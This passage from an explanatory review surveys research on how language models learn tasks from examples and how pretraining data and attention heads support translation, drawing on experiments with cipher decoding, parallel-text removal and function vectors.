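Most of the models in that experiment had no more than 13 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues tested more models above that size and added a condition meant to isolate learning. On 16 classification datasets, they compared correct labels, random labels and abstract ones, such as 0 and 1, in a prompt that gave no other hint of the task. They reassigned the abstract labels for each prompt, because models associate even "0" with negative reviews. The models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

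With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 model, and accuracy hardly rose with model size or more examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples with abstract labels to match their accuracy with ordinary correct labels. Pan and colleagues concluded that models of all sizes can recognise a task, and that the ability to learn one from examples emerges with scale.

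### How new the learned tasks are

Later work casts doubt on the claim that only large models can learn from examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with little more than a billion parameters, including some that are not pure transformers, could learn consistently swapped labels, such as "non-hate" for hateful messages. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave base models up to a dozen sentences labelled with made-up or arbitrary words, such as "foo" after a sentence about a pleasant evening and "bar" after one about a bad meal. They found that models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters used the same types of component to learn these labels.

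In their account, attention heads in the middle layers write the category of each example sentence into the vector at its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in later layers find labels stored with a matching category and copy them. Replacing an example sentence with another of the same category hardly changed the answer, but replacing it with one from the other category had a large effect. So the model learns a new name for a distinction it can already make. Pan and colleagues anticipated this possibility when they wrote that learning a new mapping might be an advanced form of recognition.

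Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, object that abstract labels leave the inputs readable, so a model can still recognise a film review and guess that the task is about sentiment. They therefore disguised the inputs. In one condition, they replaced part of the vocabulary consistently, so that "love" might always become "today". In the other, they replaced each of the same words with a different random word every time it appeared, which left no pattern to learn. Any advantage for the consistent version must come from learning within the prompt.

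With 20 examples, the consistent version scored higher in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was mostly below 6 points and never above 10, and it was no larger for a model with 70 billion parameters than for one with 8 billion. This is good evidence that models learn something from examples, but they may not be decoding the text. A model could learn that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews without decoding it as "love".

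Different parts of the network also seem to contribute to recognition and learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for two kinds of attention head: recognition heads, which make all of a task's labels more likely, and learning heads, which favour the correct label over the rest. Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads in Llama 3 8B reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Adding the recognition heads' output to a run without examples raised accuracy to roughly the level that examples give.

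Part of this result follows from how Yang and colleagues chose the heads, since removing heads that promote the labels is bound to make labels rarer. The recognition heads were also similar across seven datasets, while the learning heads varied. This is more informative, because it suggests that models use a shared mechanism to identify what kind of answer a prompt calls for. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the two abilities compete during pretraining, which suggests that they are separate.

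Most of these experiments use tasks with a few fixed answers, so the results may not carry over to translation, which has a practically unlimited number of possible outputs. In speech models, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that mismatched examples harmed transcription but had little effect on tasks with two or four possible answers. When the answers are open-ended, mismatched examples may suggest a different task. For example, French sentences paired with unrelated English ones do not look like translation. A model could therefore do badly on such a prompt even if it already knew French from pretraining.

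### Where the ability to use examples comes from

Web pages rarely contain neat lists of inputs and answers, so it is not obvious how pretraining could teach a model to use them. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that ordinary prose contains looser versions of such lists. A medical text might mention mortality rates "again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases end with a year after similar words, so the earlier one works as an example for the later one.

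To find these pairs automatically, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases and checked whether it became better at predicting the last word of a later phrase:

strength = log p(last word, after the step) − log p(last word, before the step)

A large value suggests that the phrases follow a common pattern. In the pairs with the largest values, the researchers then replaced the last word of the later phrase with a random one. They continued pretraining all four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other copies on clean text and on text with an equal number of random replacements in arbitrary places.

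The researchers tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Disrupting the parallel structures reduced accuracy, measured as the margin above chance, by 51% relative to clean text, while random replacements reduced it by 1.5%. Accuracy still fell by 38% when the researchers left exact repetitions of phrases intact, so those repetitions do not explain the effect.

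The models might have lost the ability to perform the tasks, not just to pick them up from a prompt. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 examples of each task. Models trained on the disrupted text then did about as well as those trained with random replacements, at 62.4% and 62.1% for the largest size. The disruption had therefore mostly damaged the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

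This is unusually direct evidence about what models learn from pretraining text, and it shows that a model can lose the ability to use examples and still be able to do the task. However, the models had already completed their normal pretraining, and they then learned from the altered text that parallel phrases were unreliable. A model that had never seen parallel phrases might behave differently. The tasks were also much simpler than translating or summarising.

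### Common and rare versions of the same task

If pretraining teaches tasks through examples in ordinary text, models should do better on tasks that appear there more often. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, using tasks that a simple rule always solves, so frequency should not matter.

One of these was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Efmk tqdq!". A reader can decode either message by counting back the right number of places. But people use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers online, so it is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and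 fewer than 3% with any other shift.

The shift of 13 also has the advantage that encoding and decoding are the same operation. But GPT-4 could still decode shifts of 1 and 3, which lack this property, so frequency is the better explanation.

The content of the hidden message mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

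p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how probable that answer is as text. If a model decoded perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero and the second factor would be irrelevant. In practice, the model is uncertain about the fit. In one message, some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose it rated the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and of "changed" at 0.1, but "changed" was 50 times as probable in that sentence. The products would be 0.9 and 5, giving the wrong word a probability of about 0.85.

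A translator with a strong sense of what people usually write could make the same mistake, replacing a surprising statement with a more likely one. McCoy and colleagues tested Pig Latin, a word game that moves the first consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay", but not translation between natural languages. GPT-4 scored 42% with the most common version and 23% with a rare one, though the two differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel.

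GPT-4 evidently did not have one procedure for shift ciphers that worked equally well for any shift, at least when it had to answer directly. But it could decode many new sentences with a shift of 13, so it was not just recalling decoded messages. A translation skill could be similar, working for almost any sentence in French but badly for a language with little text online. "Translating French" would then describe the skill better than "translating".

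The size of the gap also depends on the model. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, though it did best on a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models find rare tasks harder than common ones, and they found that GPT-4 decoded more messages when it wrote out its steps. The models they tested had also been trained further after pretraining, so the results do not show the effects of pretraining alone.

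### Reasoning models on the same tests

The gap between common and rare tasks is much smaller for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests with a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. On most of the standard tests, it did nearly as well on the rare versions as on the common ones.

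The differences returned when the tests were harder. o1 was clearly better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but decoded unlikely messages better with 13. With a shift of 13, its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. It also generated far more reasoning text for rare shifts and acronyms than for common ones, even where its accuracy was the same.

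*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, another early reasoning model, could decode a message in the cipher but failed to encode one with a shift of 3, even though its intermediate steps were correct. Both models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so these scores are no guide to what AI can do now, but they still help explain how a skill can become more general. A model that writes out its steps can break a rare task into common ones, such as moving one letter back 12 places, and so carry out a procedure that it cannot perform in one step.

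### What success and failure with a prompt can show

A model's success rate on a task depends on at least two things:

success rate = p(recognises the task) × p(gets it right, if it recognises the task)

A model that recognises a request to translate half the time, and then translates correctly 90% of the time, succeeds 45% of the time overall. A model that recognises the request 90% of the time and then translates correctly half the time gets the same score. The first needs a better prompt, while the second needs to be better at translating. Reynolds and McDonell therefore recommended reporting scores both with and without the cases in which the model never attempted the task.

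A failure is thus weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, particularly if researchers have tried only one prompt. Curie scored 18.7 BLEU with one prompt and nearly double that with another, so the lower score alone would have been a poor estimate of its ability to translate. The evidence becomes stronger as more varied prompts fail, but however many fail, an untried one might still work.

Success can also mislead because the model may have seen the answers. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) added translation test sentences, paired with their correct translations, to the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters. This raised the model's scores by up to 30 BLEU, while adding only the source sentences or only the translations had no consistent effect. A high score on a public test can therefore reflect memorised pairs, so new sentences provide a better test.

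Trained prompts raise a similar problem, because a long prefix contains many adjustable numbers and may supply part of a skill as well as bring out what the model had already learned. A short phrase like "TL;DR:" is very unlikely to teach a model to summarise, so if the phrase gets the model to do it, that is better evidence that the ability came from pretraining.

A model that genuinely succeeds at a task could produce the same output using mechanisms specific to that task or mechanisms shared across tasks. To tell which it uses, researchers have to change the training text or intervene inside the network.

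## What in the training text teaches translation

Parallel text, which gives the same content in two languages, is the obvious candidate for the training text that translation depends on. Code-switching, in which a writer or conversation moves between languages without translating, is another, because it also puts words from two languages in the same context.

### Accidental translations in PaLM's corpus

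Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, could translate between English and dozens of other languages, although its developers had not deliberately included translation examples in its training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched PaLM's training corpus of 780 billion tokens for text that might have taught it to translate. They divided the corpus into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document, and ran a program that labels the language of every token. They counted a piece as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five in one of 44 other languages, and about 1.4% of the pieces met this standard.

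In a sample of 100 pieces of training text containing both English and French, only 20 contained translations. Another 20 had looser connections between the languages, such as English commentary on a French novel next to a quotation from it. Of the rest, 24 had unrelated content that happened to share a web page, 21 had foreign names or references, and 10 alternated between the languages (code-switching). The remaining five were mostly mistakes by the language detector.

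Briakou and colleagues counted the translations with a sentence encoder, a network that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. Within each bilingual piece, they matched every sentence in the less common language with its nearest counterpart in the other and kept the pairs that were close enough. They found at least one pair in 0.34% of all pieces. They report over 30 million pairs in total, although their counts for individual languages add up to about 28 million, from 6.6 million for French down to about 5,000 for Gujarati. The pairs were of good quality. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard parallel corpus.

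The web pages also contained labels that introduce translations, including "French:", "Français:" and "Traduction:". When the researchers prompted PaLM with a language's own name for itself instead of its English name, translations out of English improved by 14 points on chrF, a 0-to-100 score based on overlapping runs of characters. Most of the gain came from PaLM answering in the right language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%. Accidental translations may therefore teach a model which cues signal a translation, as well as which words correspond across languages.

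To measure what the translations contributed, the researchers trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of the same corpus. Text containing translations made up 0.5% of the training examples. In one version they replaced it with other bilingual text, and in another they replaced all bilingual text with text in single languages. These are the average BLEU scores into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt and with five:

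| Training text | 1B, none | 1B, five | 8B, none | 8B, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Removing one training example in 200 cut the small model's translation score by more than half when the prompt contained no examples, while the larger model lost only 2 to 3 points. A larger model may make better use of weak evidence about how two languages correspond, and it may also learn more from translations that the search missed, some of which certainly remained. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text that the detector had labelled English still scored 17.3 without examples in the prompt, though it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet.

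Briakou and colleagues tested the smaller models only on translation, so the results cannot show whether other abilities also got worse.

### Removing every bilingual document

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, four for each pairing of English with French, German or Spanish. The corpus for each pair had 60 billion tokens of English web text and 60 billion of the other language.

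They found the bilingual documents in two stages. In the first, a language detector scored each sentence, and the researchers combined the scores, giving longer sentences more weight, to estimate the share of the document in each language. They then calculated the entropy of the mixture:

H = −(p × log p + q × log q)

where p is the share in English and q the share in the other language. Entropy is zero for a document entirely in one language and highest for an even split. The researchers kept documents above 0.1, a level that a document reaches, using natural logarithms, when just over 2% of it is in the second language. This left about 5% of the corpus.

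In the second stage, the language model Llama 3.3 70B checked whether each candidate was really bilingual and sorted those that were into three classes. About 2% of the corpus passed the check. Of that 2%, 14% was parallel text, 72% was code-switching, and 14% was miscellaneous material such as a French notice about Flash Player on an English page about forest fires. Parallel text therefore made up only about 0.3% of the corpus. For English and French, much of it came from thesis abstracts, dictionary sites and travel pages, including a listing that describes a Toronto loft in both languages. The code-switching class ranged from forum conversations and shopping pages to English articles that quoted a foreign phrase.

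For each language pair, one model learned from all the web text and another from the corpus without any bilingual documents. The researchers then restored only the parallel text for a third model and only the code-switching text for a fourth. All twelve trained on 143 billion tokens, so those with smaller corpora did not train for less time. These are their BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt:

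| Direction | All web text | No bilingual documents | Parallel text restored | Code-switching restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

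Removing the bilingual documents lowered every translation score by 41% to 69%. Restoring only the parallel text brought every score back to at least 87% of its original level. Restoring about five times as much code-switching text helped less in every translation direction, which is strong evidence that parallel text in particular matters.

Shao and colleagues report averages of 22.3, 9.8, 20.2 and 12.4 for the four columns, but the values in the rows average about 22.3, 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. The difference doesn't change the main result, but the reported averages make code-switching look less useful than it was. The researchers describe its contribution as minimal, which is right for German, but it added between 3 and 8 points for Spanish and French.

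It is unclear why German differed. The code-switching class may have contained partial translations, such as a quoted phrase with an explanation, and these may have been more common in some languages than in others. Chance could also have contributed, since the researchers trained only one model for each combination. The Spanish and French results fit somewhat better with *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that code-switching is key to multilingual abilities.

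### The wrong language and missing details

Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 translations from English to German by each model to find out what had gone wrong. The model trained on everything answered in German 86.6% of the time, compared with only 43.6% for the model trained without bilingual documents. Most of the latter's other answers were in English, even though the prompts contained five examples of English sentences with German translations.

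Its translations were also worse when it did answer in German, scoring 7.70 BLEU against 17.4. Each score covers only the sentences that the model answered in German, so the two sets may differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Answering in German less often and translating less well would each roughly halve the overall score. Restoring the parallel text fixed both problems, with the model answering in German 89.7% of the time and scoring 17.8 on those answers. The figures were only 45.2% and 6.21 when the code-switching text was restored instead, so neither problem was fixed.

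The researchers also read 100 of the weaker model's German answers. The model usually got the main event right but lost details. It left "immediately" out of "The students should receive a grant immediately" and translated a man's "kids" as "Familie" (family). These outputs are more like loose paraphrases than random errors, so the model must have learned something about how German and English correspond.

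The two failures resemble failing to recognise a task and failing to perform it. But a model that answers in English may have represented the request for German correctly and still favoured copying because it does not know the German words well enough.

### Why other abilities hardly changed

Shao and colleagues measured how closely the models' activations matched across languages. They took the vector for a sentence at a given layer and checked whether, out of 3,000 candidates, the most similar vector in the other language belonged to its translation. They ran the same test with 2,000 pairs of words. The table shows how often the nearest match was correct at three of the network's 24 layers, which they numbered from 0:

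| Layer | Sentences, all web text | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all web text | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Matching between sentences barely changed in the middle and final layers, while matching between words fell by 7 to 21 points. This fits the German translations, which kept the general meaning but not the exact words. It may also explain why other abilities survived. A model can answer a question about a foreign text from the gist, but to translate the text it needs the right word at every step.

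The sentence test may be easier, however, because a sentence contains more clues than a single word. Knowing roughly that a sentence is about a football match in Madrid could be enough to pick its translation out of 3,000 mostly unrelated sentences. The results therefore show that the models kept a coarse match between languages, but not that they represented whole sentences precisely. The researchers also did not alter the activations to check whether the lost word matches caused the bad translations.

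Removing bilingual documents from the training text lowered scores on question answering across languages only when the model had to answer in a different language from the passage. In one test, the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in another. Without bilingual documents, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4% to 27.5%, and restoring parallel text raised it to 31.7%. In a second test, only the question was in a different language, so the model could copy the answer from the passage. There, the score rose from 21.7% to 23.2% without bilingual documents.

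Scores on reasoning and language understanding also stayed much the same, but some of these tests could not have shown a decline. For example, the model trained on all the web text scored 22.9% on a German science exam with four options, which is no better than guessing. Other tests are more informative. The French score for choosing the most plausible of four endings to a situation was 38.0% with bilingual documents and 38.5% without. The corresponding scores on easy English science questions were 68.5% and 68.3%. Most of these tests use one language at a time, so they had little reason to depend on bilingual text. Still, the similar scores rule out the possibility that removing it had simply made the models worse overall.

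### Whether translations have to appear together

Parallel text might help because it gives a model the same content in both languages, or because the two versions appear together. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, compared these possibilities by training models of 1.1 billion parameters on up to 167 billion tokens, mostly of English. They added text in Indonesian and Chinese in several ways, and removed an equal amount of other text each time. The scores are BLEU with five examples in the prompt:

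| Text added | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Indonesian and Chinese sentences only | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| The same sentences and their English translations, apart | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Translations side by side, throughout training | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| Translations side by side, at the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

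The models in the third and fourth rows were trained on the same sentences for the same length of training, but putting each sentence next to its translation raised the scores by 10 to 28 points. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because in the third row a random English sentence followed each foreign one, which could have taught the model that such pairs are usually unrelated. The effect was again specific to translation, as the average score on English common-sense tests was 50.6% with the translations apart and 51.3% with them side by side.

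When the parallel text came at the start of training, the models learned to translate but lost the ability completely once that text ran out. Apparently a model needs continued exposure to translations to keep the ability, at least at this size. This may be why a small amount of parallel text scattered across a web corpus is so effective.

Qorib and colleagues also trained models with parallel text in only one direction, added at the end of training. A model trained this way from English to Indonesian scored 44.2 BLEU without examples in the prompt, but 0.07 in the opposite direction, worse than a model trained with no parallel text. Examples in the prompt did not help. This is evidence against a single skill of translating between two languages, because the same sentence pairs should have taught the word correspondences in both directions. However, the score was so low, with many nonsensical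 outputs, that the model may have lost the ability to respond to anything other than English-to-Indonesian prompts. It could have had some of the knowledge needed to translate in the opposite direction without being able to use it.

Whole documents give a less extreme result than shuffled sentences. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used English web pages and machine translations of them into French, with about 150 billion tokens available in each language. One 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on the pages and their translations as separate documents in random order, averaged 22.4 BLEU across both directions after 200 billion tokens. Having the same content in both languages therefore seems to help a model learn to translate, even if the two versions rarely appear together. However, nearly every page in this corpus had a translation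 somewhere in it, which is far from true of the web.

Joining each page to its translation made the results less stable. A model trained only on joined pages scored 0.24 BLEU after 80 billion tokens and 9.7 after 200 billion. But a model trained on joined pages for 100 billion tokens and then on separate pages for 20 billion scored 34.0, while one trained on separate pages for all 120 billion scored 19.3.

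Huang and colleagues measured how much better models predicted a French passage when the context contained its English translation instead of an unrelated English passage. The improvement was larger for models trained only on joined pages than for models trained on separate pages. The joined-page models' low BLEU scores may therefore reflect difficulty in translating on request rather than a lack of knowledge about how the languages correspond. Ordinary documents later in training seem to have made that knowledge usable.

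### Summaries in another language

Text can help even if it is not a full translation. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) used one model to write a one-sentence summary of each English document in their corpus and another to translate the summary. They then put the translated summary in front of the English document. Adding French summaries made the corpus only 4.2% larger.

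The researchers trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on English with French, Japanese, Hindi, Bengali or Swahili, and compared each with a model trained on the same documents without summaries. With summaries, average scores on tests in the other language rose for all five, by between 0.5 points (Bengali) and 8.5 points (Japanese). The researchers tested translation only for French. The score rose from 29.1 to 30.8 BLEU for French into English and stayed at about 27 for English into French.

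The difference between the directions matches the order of the text, since the model always had French in its context when predicting the related English and never the reverse. This is a milder form of the one-way learning that Qorib and colleagues observed, and it fits the next-token objective. The gain was small, but both models had also trained on ordinary web text from which the researchers had not removed bilingual documents.

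Wang and colleagues also trained models with the same summaries kept as separate documents. For Hindi and Bengali, this worked worse than adding no summaries, while for Swahili it worked about as well as joining them. For French into English, joining them worked better throughout training.

Activation patching gave further evidence that the pairing matters. The researchers asked a model to translate the Japanese word for "region" into English, but replaced its activations at that word with ones from a prompt containing the Japanese word for "cat". If the model then answered "cat", the replacement activations contained the meaning in a form the model could express in English. Averaged over different starting layers, this worked 58.8% of the time for the model trained with joined summaries, 37.2% with separate summaries and 39.8% with none. For Hindi and Bengali, the rates were also higher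 with joined summaries than with separate ones.

A summary leaves out most of the document and matches few of its sentences, so models can evidently learn correspondences between languages from text that is only loosely parallel. This makes it harder to say exactly which training text teaches translation. Some of what Shao and colleagues classed as code-switching is probably also loosely parallel to the text around it, which might explain why it helped Spanish and French.

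### What survives without parallel text

The models trained without bilingual documents could still translate to some extent, scoring between 5 and 15 BLEU. Part of this remaining ability may come from translations that the filter missed. A long English article that explains one French word, as the WebText sentence about "parfum" does, would probably fall below the entropy threshold.

Models can also learn some translation from words that are spelled alike in two languages. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages with no parallel text except what occurred by accident. The model first learned to translate words written with the same tokens in both languages, which it could do by copying. English shares many words with French, German and Spanish, so a model that copies part of the source will sometimes be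 right. Copying also causes errors, as when the model was asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, copied the first token and wrote "irréparable".

The models did more than copy. Their German outputs contained ordinary German words in sensible sentences, and they still matched most sentences to their translations. Models seem able to learn roughly similar representations of two languages from separate text in each, perhaps because people write about many of the same things in both. Better knowledge of a language can also improve translation later. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Xhosa text alone gave most of the benefit of fine-tuning on translations.

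Translation passes the training-data test, with qualifications. In small models and for closely related languages, one class of documents, about 0.3% of the corpus, accounts for roughly half of the translation score but little of the performance on the other tests. Translation may depend more on these documents when the languages share less vocabulary. The scores for Chinese and Indonesian suggest this, but those models were also trained on much less text in either language.

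Larger models may depend less on translations in their training text, since removing them hurt PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version much less than the smaller one. Parallel text can still help at that size. In *Bridging Linguistic Gaps*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B with 3.7 million sentence pairs for each of four language pairs and report gains of up to 11.9 BLEU. But adding concentrated parallel text to a trained model does not show how much the model had relied on the scattered translations in its original corpus. Nobody has repeated the removal experiment on a model close to the size of today's leading ones.

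The experiments also do not show whether translation is separate from summarising. Shao and colleagues compared translation with question answering, reasoning and language understanding, but did not test whether their models could still summarise. The models' tendency to keep the main event and lose the details suggests that they might have been able to, since a good summary can leave out "immediately".

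## Which parts of the network carry out translation

A model might store what it learns from parallel text in the same components it uses to read and write a single language. To test this, researchers intervene on individual components, mostly attention heads, and measure how the translations change.

### How activation patching works

A prompt might contain two examples and an unfinished third, such as "green → vert, red → rouge, yellow →". A model that has picked up the task continues with "jaune". The word "yellow" doesn't indicate that the answer should be in French, so some attention heads must bring information from the examples to the final arrow, where the model makes its prediction.

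To find those heads, a researcher also writes a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original but lacks something the model needs. Mismatched answers would do, as in "green → chien, red → lundi, yellow →". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces the output of one head with its output from the original prompt, and checks whether "jaune" becomes more likely:

effect of a head = log p(jaune | corrupted prompt, head's output replaced) − log p(jaune | corrupted prompt)

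If the probability of "jaune" rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the effect is the natural log of 5, or about 1.6. A head that plays no part has an effect near zero. Researchers usually insert the head's average output over many prompts for the same task, so that the replacement reflects the task rather than the wording of one prompt.

Patching shows whether a component can restore a behaviour, while ablation shows whether the model needs the component.

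The components that patching can find depend on the corrupted prompt. In the example, the mismatched answers are still in French. A head that signals only "answer in French" would have much the same output on both prompts, so patching would not detect it.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, applied this method to more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital and translating English words into French. Their corrupted prompts paired each input with a random answer, and they averaged each head's effect over all the tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, the ten heads with the largest effects attended mostly to the answers in the examples. For each task, the researchers added these heads' outputs together:

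function vector = sum of the ten heads' average outputs on prompts for that task

They then gave GPT-J a new word with no examples and added the vector to the activations at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six representative tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, where they used 100 heads, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. With the vector, GPT-J correctly translated 44.7% of the English words into French. The tests included only words that the model got right with ten examples in the prompt, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

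The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completed 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours". Sometimes it then translated the rest of the sentence, although the examples used to compute the vector contained only single words.

A function vector is the same for every input, so it cannot contain the translation of a particular word, such as the French for "daily". Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference in a computer program, which identifies a procedure without carrying it out. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers after the point where it is added have to act on it.

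In GPT-J, the same ten heads supplied the vectors for every task, so translation had its own vector but shared its heads with the other tasks. This is partly a result of the method, which averages over tasks and so favours heads that matter to many of them.

The researchers also tried to build vectors for new tasks by adding and subtracting existing ones. To name the capital of the last country in a list, they took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. This gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten ordinary examples. The same method gave only 6% for translating the last word in a list, compared with 45% for ten examples. Evidently, choosing a word and translating it are not always separate steps that can be combined by adding vectors.

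Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found something similar. They took the model's whole activation vector at the final arrow, in an intermediate layer. To keep the vector from depending on the word that the model would have to process, they ended the examples with an unrelated word such as "plum". They then inserted the vector into a run that contained only a new word and an arrow. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that examples gave. These are some of the results for translating single words:

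| Model and direction | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, English to French | 4% | 78% | 88% |
| LLaMA 7B, French to English | 15% | 66% | 70% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to French | 16% | 28% | 60% |
| Pythia 2.8B, French to English | 10% | 64% | 82% |

In the smaller model, the vector was much less effective for translating into French than into English, so one vector does not always capture everything the examples provide.

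In another test, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for a different one. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense and the vector was for adding "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. This test did not include translation.

They also converted vectors directly into words, as if each vector had already reached the network's output. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the 20 most likely tokens included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. The same procedure on Pythia 12B and GPT-J gave only unrelated words, so the method is not a reliable way to read a task from a vector.

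All 18 tasks had one-token answers. The experiments did not show how the network forms a task vector or uses it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

### Heads that help translate single words

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for components that matter specifically to translation. Their prompts for Llama 2 7B gave an English word such as "cloud", followed by the Chinese name for Chinese and a colon. The corrupted prompts replaced the language's name with "Nothing". They used path patching, which measures how much one component influences another component or the output along a chosen route through the network.

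Fewer than 5% of the attention heads changed the correct word's score by more than 1%. Most of these important heads were in layers 12 to 20 or in the last two layers. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared over 60% of their important heads, and the two directions between one pair of languages shared over 70%. Disabling the important heads sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling random ones changed it by no more than about 2%.

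Zhang and colleagues sorted the important heads by the tokens they attended to. Source heads attended to the word to translate, indicator heads to language names and punctuation, and positional heads to neighbouring tokens. MLPs from about layer 15 then combined this information. When the model translated the German or Russian word for "book" into Chinese, the MLPs' contributions in layers 16 to 26 were most similar to the English word. This fits other evidence that models process many languages through representations close to English, although the detailed comparison covered only one word.

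Where an attention head attends is weak evidence of its function. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied translations that depend on earlier sentences, for example to choose the gender of a pronoun. How much attention a head gave to the relevant words did not necessarily match its effect on performance. They also found general-purpose heads that improved translations by attending to several kinds of relation between words.

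As a further check, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the important heads on translations. This raised the BLEU score for Chinese to English from 15.6 to 21.3. Training the whole model raised it to 20.4, and training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters raised it to 16.9. For German to English, training the important heads raised the score from 24.8 to 37.1, but training random parameters raised it to 32.5, so much of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right heads.

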